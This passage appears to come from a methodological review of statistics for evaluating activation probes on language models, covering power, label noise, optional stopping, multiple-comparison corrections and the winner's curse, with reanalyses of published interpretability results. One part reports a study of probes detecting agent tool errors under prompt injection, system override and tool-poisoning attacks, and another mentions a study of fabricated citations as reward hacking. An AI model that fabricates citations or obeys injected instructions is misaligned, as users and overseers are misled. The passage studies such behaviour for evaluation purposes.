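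The R package ROCpower, by Riesthuis, automates this for independent items. *Ready to ROC?* gives an example comparing the memory of 100 drunk and 100 sober participants, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.70. Each participant judges two items that they studied and two new ones. The simulated power is 74%, and Hanley and McNeil's variances give the same figure. In another example, the AUROCs are 0.60 and 0.75, and the researchers want to show a difference of more than 0.10. Raising the number of items of each kind from two to ten increases the power from 29% to 85%. That increase matches what independent judgements would give, but judgements by the same participant are unlikely to be independent.

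For differences in accuracy, *evalci* offers a formula and a simulation. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, so it usually overestimates the number of items needed when both models answer the same questions. The simulation can account for the questions' shared difficulty.

### A method made for probes

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to calculate how much data is needed to compare two probes that differ in the language model they read or in the type of classifier. A researcher first runs a pilot and notes the difference in accuracy between the two probes. The researcher then applies a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can fall short of the best possible classifier of its kind. If the shortfall is less than half the observed difference for both probes, training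 on limited data cannot have reversed their order. The researcher solves the bound for the number of training items that meets this condition, and makes the test set a fixed fraction of that number.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared probes that predict a sentence's tense from BERT and GloVe representations. The method gave estimates of between 158,000 and 4.6 million training items, depending on the size of the pilot. But when they estimated the power directly, by repeatedly drawing subsets of the test data and applying a paired test, 4,096 test items and 16,384 training items were enough. The method's estimates are unstable because they depend on the inverse square of the difference measured in the pilot. The estimate of 4.6 million came from a pilot in which that difference happened to be 0.9 percentage points instead of the usual 3 to 5.

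The bound also contains a mistake. It depends on the number of possible classifiers, which Zhu and colleagues count as 2³² × (D + 1) for a probe with D + 1 weights that can each take 2³² values. The correct number is 2³² raised to the power D + 1. This correction raises a recommendation of about 325,000 items to roughly 115 million. In another of their examples, with 65,536 training items and 4,096 dimensions, it raises the maximum shortfall in accuracy from 0.039 to 1.67. Accuracy can't fall short by more than 1, so the corrected bound is useless in that example.

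A better bound would not make the method suitable here, because it determines the size of the training set and concerns accuracy instead of AUROC. The precision of a comparison between two frozen detectors depends on the test set. The paper's direct estimate of power by subsampling is more useful, and a researcher could adapt it to AUROC by replacing the statistical test.

In a third experiment, a linear probe and a small neural network were still indistinguishable with 16,400 test items. Zhu and colleagues concluded that this comparison "collapses", meaning there is no difference to find, but an equivalence test would have been the proper way to check.

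### Wrong labels

Grading mistakes make a lift harder to detect. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a share b of those labelled right are actually wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to either detector's scores, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Both detectors lose the same proportion of their advantage over chance, so the lift is also multiplied by 1 − a − b. With balanced classes and 5% wrong labels in each, a lift of 0.03 becomes 0.027. The number of items needed rises from about 1,030 to 1,370 per class, partly because the AUROCs are also lower.

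Grading mistakes do more damage when wrong answers are rare. If 5% of answers are wrong and the grader mislabels 2% of each class, 28% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. The lift falls from 0.03 to 0.022, and the study needs almost 23,000 answers instead of 14,360. Checking by hand only the answers labelled wrong, which are 7% of the total, would remove nearly all of the problem.

More data helps only if the grader's mistakes are random. If the grader tends to reject long answers, the probe can learn that pattern, and the lift may then partly measure how well each detector predicts those mistakes. A larger sample would only estimate that misleading lift more precisely.

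### Adding data until the result is significant

Generating and grading a few hundred more answers is often easy, so a researcher with a p-value of 0.06 may be tempted to add some and test again. Each new test is another chance for a false positive. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the overall false-positive rate for a researcher who tests at the 5% level after every equal-sized batch and stops at the first significant result. When there is no true difference, the rate is 8.3% with two tests, 14% with five and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

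The gain of 0.067 that Mishra and colleagues measured from adding hidden states has a p-value of about 0.057, just far enough above 0.05 that a researcher might want to collect more data and test again. If someone added 135 families and tested all 270 at the usual 0.05 level, the 8.3% false positive rate would apply. Someone who hadn't planned to test twice should treat the first 135 families as a pilot and run the test only on new ones.

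Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting larger and larger datasets until the comparison has enough power. This is safe if power is calculated for a lift chosen in advance. But they estimate power from the observed results, and that estimate is high when the difference is already significant, so stopping when it is high enough is much the same as stopping at significance.

Researchers who want to test before all the data is collected can plan a group-sequential design, which medical trials have used for decades. The simplest version, by Pocock, applies the same stricter threshold at every test. With five planned tests, each one requires a p-value below 0.016, and the maximum sample has to be about 23% larger to keep 80% power. A design by O'Brien and Fleming is very strict early on and requires a p-value below 0.041 at the last of five tests. Its maximum sample is only about 3% larger, so it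 suits a researcher who expects to use the whole sample but wants to stop early if the lift is very large. Both designs require the probe to stay unchanged between tests. If a study stops early, its estimate of the lift tends to be too high.

Evaluators can also adjust the sample size without looking at the lift. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* does this for two medical tests applied to the same patients, where the number needed depends on how common the disease is and how often the tests disagree. For a probe, the equivalent inputs are the error rate and the variance of the placement-value differences. A script can calculate both from the first few hundred answers and print only the new sample size, so nobody sees which detector is ahead. If the plan assumed 10% of answers would be wrong and only 5% are, the target for a lift of 0.03 would rise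 from 7,370 answers to 14,360.

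## Allowing for many layers, positions and scores

Trying many probes on the same test items raises the chance of a lucky result, just as testing again after every batch of data does. The remedy depends on whether the researcher wants to pick one probe or make a separate claim about each comparison.

### Counting the variants

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a sweep over layers, four ways of pooling activations across tokens and three penalty strengths. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 32 × 4 × 3 = 384 variants. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considers three classifiers and three choices of tokens, or 720 variants over the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. It scored far fewer than 720 because it tuned them in stages, starting with every fifth layer.

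Comparing 384 variants with three baselines on each of four datasets produces 4,608 lifts, any of which could be reported in an abstract. Some choices are easy to overlook. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which in effect uses the test data to set each probe's direction. With the study's 124 positive and 76 negative samples, a useless probe would score about 0.53 on average instead of 0.50.

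### What reporting the best one does

Suppose that no variant has any true lift, and that their estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error. The best one will still look good:

| Independent variants | Expected best lift, in standard errors | Expected best lift if SE = 0.02 | Chance that the best has z above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.023 | 12% |
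| 32 | 2.07 | 0.041 | 56% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 | 92% |
| 384 | 2.95 | 0.059 | over 99.9% |

With 32 variants, luck alone produces an apparent lift of 0.041, more than the 0.03 a researcher might reasonably expect from a real lift. This bias is proportional to the standard error, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 17 times as many items.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a simulation study of randomised experiments, found that it is worst with small samples, noisy measurements and variants that are nearly tied. A variant that is far better than the others will usually win despite the noise, so its estimate has little bias.

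In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data raises the score for models of brain recordings. In 36 cases, they compared the best test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 and was at most 0.191. In 9 of the cases, choosing on test data reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer beat the output layer. Some of the 0.034 may not be bias, because noisy validation data can also lead to choosing a layer that is truly worse.

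Choosing the best of many configurations can add little bias when the test set is large and the configurations are similar. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) scored about 944 configurations on the same 2,700 test responses. To measure the bias, they split the responses into random halves 400 times, each time choosing the best of 84 configurations on one half and scoring it on the other. On average, the AUROC was only 0.002 higher on the half used for choosing. Their published interval implies that 84 equally good and independent configurations would have produced a difference of about 0.02. But these configurations were far from independent, since each combined one of four probes with the same second detector, using one of 21 weights.

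### Why similar layers inflate the result less

Because the residual stream is a running sum, probes on neighbouring layers read similar activations and make similar errors. Comparing them all with the same baseline makes their lifts even more alike. If every pair of lifts has correlation ρ, each lift's error consists of a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part doesn't affect which variant wins and averages zero, so

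expected best lift = √(1 − ρ) × expected best lift for independent variants

With 32 variants and a standard error of 0.02, a ρ of 0.9 reduces the bias from 0.041 to 0.013. Real layers don't all have the same correlation, but a bootstrap can estimate the bias directly:

1. Score every test item with the baseline and all the frozen variants.
2. Resample whole questions and recalculate every lift on that same resample.
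3. Subtract each variant's original lift from its resampled lift, which leaves only noise.
4. Record the largest of these differences, and average it over a few thousand resamples.

The average estimates the bias when all variants are equally good. If some are truly better, the bias is smaller.

A permutation test can also account for the search. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that separates true from false statements. To test the result, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within each of 45 pairs, reran the scan of 29 layers, and recorded the highest AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, the best layer averaged 0.588 with the swapped labels and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. The real labels gave 0.938. If the statements and layers had all been independent, the best layer would have averaged about 0.62 by chance.

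This only works if every layer gets the same shuffled labels, because shuffling separately for each layer would destroy the correlation that the test has to account for, as Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Mistake, Three Layers*. They probed a protein-structure model with 48 blocks to find the first block where a signal becomes readable. One possible rule is to require three consecutive blocks above a threshold that each block passes by chance 5% of the time. If the blocks were independent, such a run would occur by chance in about 0.5% of scans, but it occurred in 12% to 17% of theirs. Requiring five blocks reduced the rate to between 4% and 7%. So although correlation makes the best layer less misleading, it makes a run of good layers more so, since three significant neighbours may be little more evidence than one.

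More data doesn't remove every effect of selection. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) replaced their trained direction with random ones and still chose the best of 17 layers. The average AUROC was 0.71 on a set of regulatory cases, and it was still 0.586 on a sentiment task with 2,000 pairs of examples. This is probably because some random directions contain information about the label, and selection finds them. Researchers can therefore use random directions to estimate how much of a probe's score required training, in addition to shuffling the labels to estimate how much came from luck.

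### Choosing one variant

A researcher who needs only one probe can choose it on separate data. They can compare any number of variants this way, and the usual interval for the chosen probe's lift needs no correction as long as they didn't use the test set to choose. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, which leaves the evaluation sets untouched. The same approach can test whether adding a new family of probes helps. Researchers have done this for sparse-autoencoder probes by choosing one winner with the new family among the candidates and another without it, then comparing the two.

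When labels are scarce, nested cross-validation can choose the layer as well as the penalty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it to predict whether a model would solve each of 444 programming tasks, comparing 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalties within each of 50 random training sets. The AUROC on the held-out tasks averaged 0.881. That average describes the whole procedure rather than any one layer, because layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 was chosen 13 times and every other layer was chosen at least twice. The choice mattered little, since the layers' cross-validated AUROCs were all between 0.873 and 0.878. Di Cicco gives an interval of ±0.008, but the 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, even a frozen detector scored on all of them would have an interval of about ±0.03.

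The best layer can also change when researchers repeat their measurements, as it did in five of the six models that *A Heckler in the Hidden State* remeasured.

Cho and colleagues concluded from nested cross-validation that selection had not inflated their AUROCs. The ordinary cross-validation score was 0.005 higher than the nested one for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large. But the ordinary version always used eight dimensions instead of choosing the number that scored best, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of reporting the best score. The scores also varied between folds by 0.04 to 0.05, enough to hide a small bias.

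If no data can be set aside, a researcher can correct the winner's interval instead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method that works for any pattern of correlation between the candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias. In simulations in *Valuing Winners*, some resampling corrections overcorrected when candidates were nearly tied, making the winner look worse than it was.

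### Making several claims

A selection set doesn't help a researcher who wants to report on six datasets and say which of them show a lift. Suppose the six comparisons have these p-values:

| Comparison | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
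| D | 0.042 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.048 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, the first five are significant. But if there were no true lifts and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.0083. Only A is significant. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

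**Holm** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here A and B pass and C fails. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never gives fewer significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values. Software often reports Holm-adjusted p-values, which for A and B are 6 × 0.003 = 0.018 and 5 × 0.009 = 0.045.

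**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/6, finds the largest k that passes, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. F, E and D fail but C passes, so A, B and C are significant. It is guaranteed to control this rate if the tests are independent or positively correlated in a certain way. This method suits a broad search for promising datasets, where a few false leads are acceptable.

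**Simultaneous intervals** use the bootstrap to take correlation into account:

1. Resample whole questions and recalculate all six lifts on the same resample.
2. For each lift, subtract the original estimate, divide by its standard error and ignore the sign.
3. Record the largest of the six values, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded values, c, and use lift ± c × SE as the interval for each comparison.

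All six intervals will contain their true lifts about 95% of the time. If the six lifts are independent, c is about 2.63 and only A's interval excludes zero. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, c falls to about 2.30 and the intervals for A, B and C all exclude zero.

Correcting a permutation test for many layers also requires more permutations. The smallest p-value that 100 shuffles can produce is 1/101. With 21 layers, Holm's method multiplies that by 21, giving 0.21, so no layer could be significant, however strong its signal. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) therefore compares its probe with 2,000 random directions, which allows an adjusted p-value as low as 0.01.

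A stricter threshold also takes more items. For a true lift of 0.03 with 80% power, AUROCs near 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two detectors' AUROCs, the numbers are:

| Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Items per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,030 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 1,590 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 2,100 |
| 72 | 0.0007 | 2,350 |
| 384 | 0.00013 | 2,860 |

Testing 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction doubles the number of items needed. If one good layer is enough, choosing it on 515 items per class and testing it on another 1,030 takes fewer items, for a total of 1,545 per class. Simultaneous intervals would need about 1,500 per class if all the layers' lifts had a correlation of 0.9 with one another.

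### Seventy-two comparisons

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep tested probes on AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. An error was a step whose tool call didn't match the reference. They trained the probes only on ordinary runs and tested them on held-out tasks under four conditions: ordinary runs and three kinds of attack. The baselines were three raw measures of output uncertainty, with no fitting to the labels. These were the AUROCs:

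| Model | Condition | Steps | Probe | Token entropy | Negative log-probability | Disagreement among outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | ordinary | 303 | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | prompt injection | 307 | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | system override | 270 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | tool poisoning | 323 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
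| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 315 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prompt injection | 327 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | system override | 282 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | tool poisoning | 331 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ordinary | 337 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | prompt injection | 380 | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
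| Qwen2.5-14B | system override | 309 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | tool poisoning | 352 | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

They also calculated average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged steps are real errors. Three models, four conditions, three baselines and two metrics make 72 comparisons, 36 of them using AUROC. The probe had the higher AUROC in only 4 of those 36, each time against the baseline based on disagreement among outputs.

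Bhandari and Lingthep ran a permutation test for each comparison, swapping the two detectors' scores on whole tasks, and applied Holm's method separately to the 36 AUROC comparisons and the 36 for average precision. The six significant comparisons all favoured output uncertainty over the probe and all came from Qwen2.5-14B under system override. There, the probe trailed the three baselines by 0.30 to 0.33 in AUROC and by 0.21 to 0.25 in average precision. Each of the six had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, the lowest that 10,000 permutations allow in a family of 36. With two families, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 10%, but these six would also be significant in a single family of 72.

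They also calculated simultaneous bootstrap intervals for all 72 comparisons, and 22 of those intervals excluded zero. They report the two procedures' counts separately and attribute the gap between them to how each procedure handles uncertainty. The number of comparisons can't explain the gap, because the bootstrap procedure covered more comparisons and still detected more differences.

One likely reason is that the comparisons were correlated. They all used the same 96 tasks, and the AUROCs of token entropy and log-probability never differed by more than 0.014. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation, while Holm's method allows for the worst-case dependence between comparisons.

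How the scores were swapped may matter more. Bhandari and Lingthep describe swapping them but don't mention converting them to a common scale first. If they swapped raw values, each shuffled ranking mixed probabilities with entropies, which would make the shuffled differences much too variable and the test too weak. That would help explain why entropy's leads of 0.16 to 0.21 for Qwen2.5-7B were not significant. With about 300 steps, a gap that large would usually be around three or more standard errors from zero. Rerunning the test on ranks would show whether this is the cause.

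Until then, the other 66 comparisons should not count as ties. For Qwen2.5-7B, output uncertainty was ahead in all 24 comparisons. The study does not support the claim that these probes beat output confidence, and the two procedures differ only in how many of the probe's losses are clear.

### A plan fixed in advance

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered hypotheses, analyses and exclusion rules before querying any model. One of the four experiments asked whether a probe could tell a model's invented citations from its real ones, and the plan gave each measurement a different role:

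- **Primary probe.** Naboulsi trained it on 4,026 true and false general-knowledge statements, chose the layer on 502 others, and then applied it to 4,587 citations.
- **Sanity check.** Before touching the citations, the probe had to match the published performance of similar probes on true and false answers. It scored 0.947, within the published range of 0.83 to 0.95, although on a different benchmark.
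- **Secondary probe.** This one trained on citations and was tested on citations from other questions.
- **Guardrail.** The signal would count as a sign of fabrication only if the probe beat another probe trained to predict the question's difficulty.

The primary probe failed, with an AUROC of 0.434. Naboulsi retrained it 20 times on shuffled labels, and 30% of those probes scored at least as far from 0.5. Choosing another layer would not have helped, because no layer scored above 0.528. The failure is informative because the sanity check showed that the probe had learned its original task.

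The secondary probe scored 0.886 on 2,293 citations, and the difficulty probe scored 0.522. The secondary probe became the main result under a rule in the plan because it beat the primary one by more than 0.10. This gave the experiment two chances to reach its target of 0.70, but 0.886 is too far above the target for that to matter. The guardrail is weaker than it looks because Naboulsi estimated difficulty from only four answers per question, which makes the measure noisy and easy to beat. The experiment also had no output-confidence baseline, so it doesn't show a lift in the sense used here.

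Naboulsi also had to change the plan. The registered main test used a model with 70 billion parameters, but Naboulsi only had the resources to run a compressed model with 8 billion. The paper describes the original hypothesis as untested, and readers can check this only because the plan was registered.

For two of the other experiments, the plan listed five tests each and applied Holm's method separately to each set of five, so the strictest threshold was 0.01. With twelve models, the key tests had 73% power at the 0.05 level and, by a normal approximation, about 50% at 0.01. Adding three models raised power to 83% and about 63%, respectively.

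### When no correction is needed

A single comparison specified in advance needs no correction, even if the study also reports other layers for description. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a probe-based test for whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, tests one pre-registered number without correcting across layers. It recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg correction only for audits of several benchmarks or models.

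A claim that requires every test to succeed also needs no correction. Suppose a researcher will claim that a probe beats output confidence only if it beats entropy, log-probability and P(True). Each test can use the 0.05 level, because if the claim is false, the probe fails to beat at least one of these baselines, and the test against that baseline has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. A claim that the probe beats at least one of the three does need a correction. Naboulsi used the stricter rule for two ways of coding the same variable, requiring both to be significant. An earlier draft had reported whichever version was significant, which would raise the false-positive rate to 9.75% if the two tests were independent.

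Researchers can also test several claims in a fixed order, each at the 0.05 level, if they stop at the first result that isn't significant. For example, they might test the pooled lift first and the within-question lift only if the pooled lift is significant.

Sometimes a result is so far above chance that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't change the conclusion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.686 as its weakest main result, about 7.2 standard errors above chance. A Bonferroni correction over 49 layers requires only about 3.3. Passing that threshold rules out chance but doesn't remove the upward bias in the AUROC.

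*Detection Without Correction* (2026) gave each probe the best of five token positions at its optimal layer, but output confidence still had the higher AUROC in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157. Choosing the best position could only have helped the probes, so it can't explain why they lost in those six models. It could explain the probes' leads of 0.008 and 0.032 in the two smallest models.

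## Interpretability claims that did not hold up

Some interpretability claims that later failed were due to chance, which correcting for multiple comparisons guards against. Others depended on a weak baseline or on a clue in the dataset, or held only for the dataset or model that researchers tried first. More labelled items would have exposed a few of these problems, but would have made other flawed results look more certain by narrowing their confidence intervals.

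### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

The features of a sparse autoencoder often correspond to recognisable concepts, so researchers hoped that probes on these features would beat probes on raw activations. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage on one dataset. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues reported an advantage on several safety-related datasets. Both studies used an ordinary activation probe as the baseline, not output confidence, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

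Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features outperform classifiers trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and the test sets averaged 1,945 examples. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

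They then tested whether feature probes help someone who already has the other methods. On each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and feature probes together, and compared the test AUROCs of the two chosen methods. With plenty of balanced training data, a feature probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

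Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes in conditions that should have suited them: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, randomly flipped labels, and test prompts that differed from the training prompts. The probes showed no average gain in any of these conditions. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts, but only 0.64 on their French translations.

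The earlier result probably came largely from how Bricken and colleagues combined information across tokens. They took the maximum of each feature, and of each number in the raw activations, over the whole text. A maximum makes sense for a feature that stays at zero until its concept appears, but a single number in the raw activations rarely means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when the feature probes used max-pooling and the baselines still read only the last token, then fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, but the paper describes using 60, so the exact rates are uncertain. Gallifant and colleagues likewise compared their multi-token method only with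 single-token baselines.

Trying to strengthen such a baseline by simple averaging can make it worse. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that a probe on the average of normalised activations did much worse than one on the last token.

Later evidence is mixed. Chanin's work on benchmark noise suggests that a suite of 113 datasets can detect quite small differences between autoencoders, so noise probably doesn't explain the lack of a gain. But Subhnil and colleagues found in 2026 that features from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, beat ordinary hidden states at diagnosing failed maths attempts. That result covers only one task, though, and Kantamneni and colleagues also found individual datasets on which feature probes did better.

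### A detector of task type

ReDeEP is a method for detecting hallucinations, here meaning answers that the source documents in the prompt don't support. It measures how much the model attends to those documents and how strongly the model's feed-forward layers change its prediction. ReDeEP's designers treat a strong change as a sign that the model is relying on stored knowledge. On the RAGTruth benchmark, two versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.746 for LLaMA-2 7B.

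RAGTruth combines question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text. Models hallucinate far more often on the last task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others. The rule achieved an AUROC of 0.712 without using the content of the answer or the model's activations.

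The published precision and recall figures imply a test set of 450 answers, 150 for each task. Hallucinations appear in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The rule, which flags every data-to-text answer, therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and does not flag 197 of the 224 sound ones (88%). For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, which gives the reported 0.712.

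Bulut's split of pooled AUROC into within-question and between-question parts works equally well for tasks:

| Pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer | Share of pairs | ReDeEP, first version | Task rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same task | 27% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| From different tasks | 73% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. It beat the rule by 0.02 to 0.03, but with 450 answers the standard error of that difference is probably about 0.024. The test set is therefore too small to show whether ReDeEP is better than the rule, although it easily shows that ReDeEP is better than chance.

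Other probes could use the same shortcut. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and Dubanowska and colleagues found that a linear probe could recognise them with an AUROC of 1.0. A linear hallucination probe did somewhat better than the rule, with an AUROC of 0.795 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. But linear probes trained and tested on a single task scored only 0.56 to 0.60 in another comparison, which used the layer that had done best on the whole benchmark. The choice of layer may explain some of the higher figures.

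Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, and none transferred to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The detectors' AUROCs on SQuAD were between 0.48 and 0.55.

### Answers left in the prompt

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six question sets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences between the two texts, even if the model is not uncertain.

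As a control, they measured how closely the wording of each answer matched the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. This text score had an AUROC of 0.98 on the question set HaluEval, but only 0.89, 0.71 and 0.69 on the other three leaking sets. Because the score needs the reference answer, it measures how much the benchmark gives away and could not work as a detector in practice. The effect of the leak is clearest in a direct test on HaluEval, where DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed to read changes between layers, scored 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

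Some probes still beat output confidence after the leak was controlled for. On HaluBench, which the paper describes as containing freely generated answers, DRIFT scored 0.915 and an older probe, SAPLMA, scored 0.911, compared with 0.56 for raw log-probability and 0.60 for P(True). A logistic regression fitted to several log-probability statistics reached 0.76, and using it as the baseline cuts DRIFT's lift from at least 0.31 to about 0.15. HaluBench may also contain surface clues, because the text score was 0.77 on this set, even though the paper says elsewhere that it was near chance on generated answers.

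The results on RAGTruth are harder to interpret. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. They describe holding out a fifth of the 500 answers for testing, which would leave about 31 hallucinated answers. With so few, a useless detector's score would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a score of 0.57 could easily arise by chance, especially as the best of many. More items would help here, because the test can't distinguish a weak detector from a useless one.

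### A truth direction without labels

In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find a direction for truth in a model's activations without any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trained a probe to minimise the average of

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements. The first term requires them to add up to 1, since exactly one statement should be true. The second stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten question sets, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

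Truth satisfies both conditions, but so do many other properties, including any yes-or-no fact about the question. For example, if h is 1 when the question mentions an animal and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h has zero loss on every question. A probe that tracks truth cannot have a lower loss, however many questions are added. Training therefore produces a truth probe only if truth is the easiest such property to read from the activations.

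This was also a problem in practice. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Farquhar and colleagues and by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that the probe could end up identifying sentences with negations.

Training a probe on labeled statements rules out any property that doesn't match truth in the training data, but the probe can still learn one that matches truth there and not in new data. SAPLMA, introduced by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, is a supervised probe trained on true and false statements. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann reduced its performance to chance by negating the test sentences. The probe may have learned something like "true and contains no negation".

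More recent results support narrower claims than that of a universal direction for truth. SAPLMA did well on HaluBench after training on other items from the same set. But when Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench and tested it on the other five sets, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.60. Naboulsi's probe worked on general-knowledge statements but failed on citations. Larger test sets would have made each AUROC estimate more precise, but detecting the failure to transfer required testing on a different dataset.

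### Zero successes in 400 trials

A claim can also appear to fail because the second test was too narrow. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can notice changes to their own activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it read a request about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if its reply was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the concept.

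With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. If the 20% means 10 of 50, the 95% confidence interval is 11% to 33%. Choosing the best setting on the same trials probably raised the estimate slightly.

In 2026, an independent researcher tried to reproduce this on a different model, Llama-3.1-405B, and got no successes in 400 trials. The researcher ran 20 trials for each combination of two concepts ("love" and "all caps"), five injection strengths and two prompt formats. The main test covered only layer 84 of 126. Neither concept was among the 50 words that Lindsey's 20% figure was based on.

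If every trial is independent and has the same success rate p, the chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

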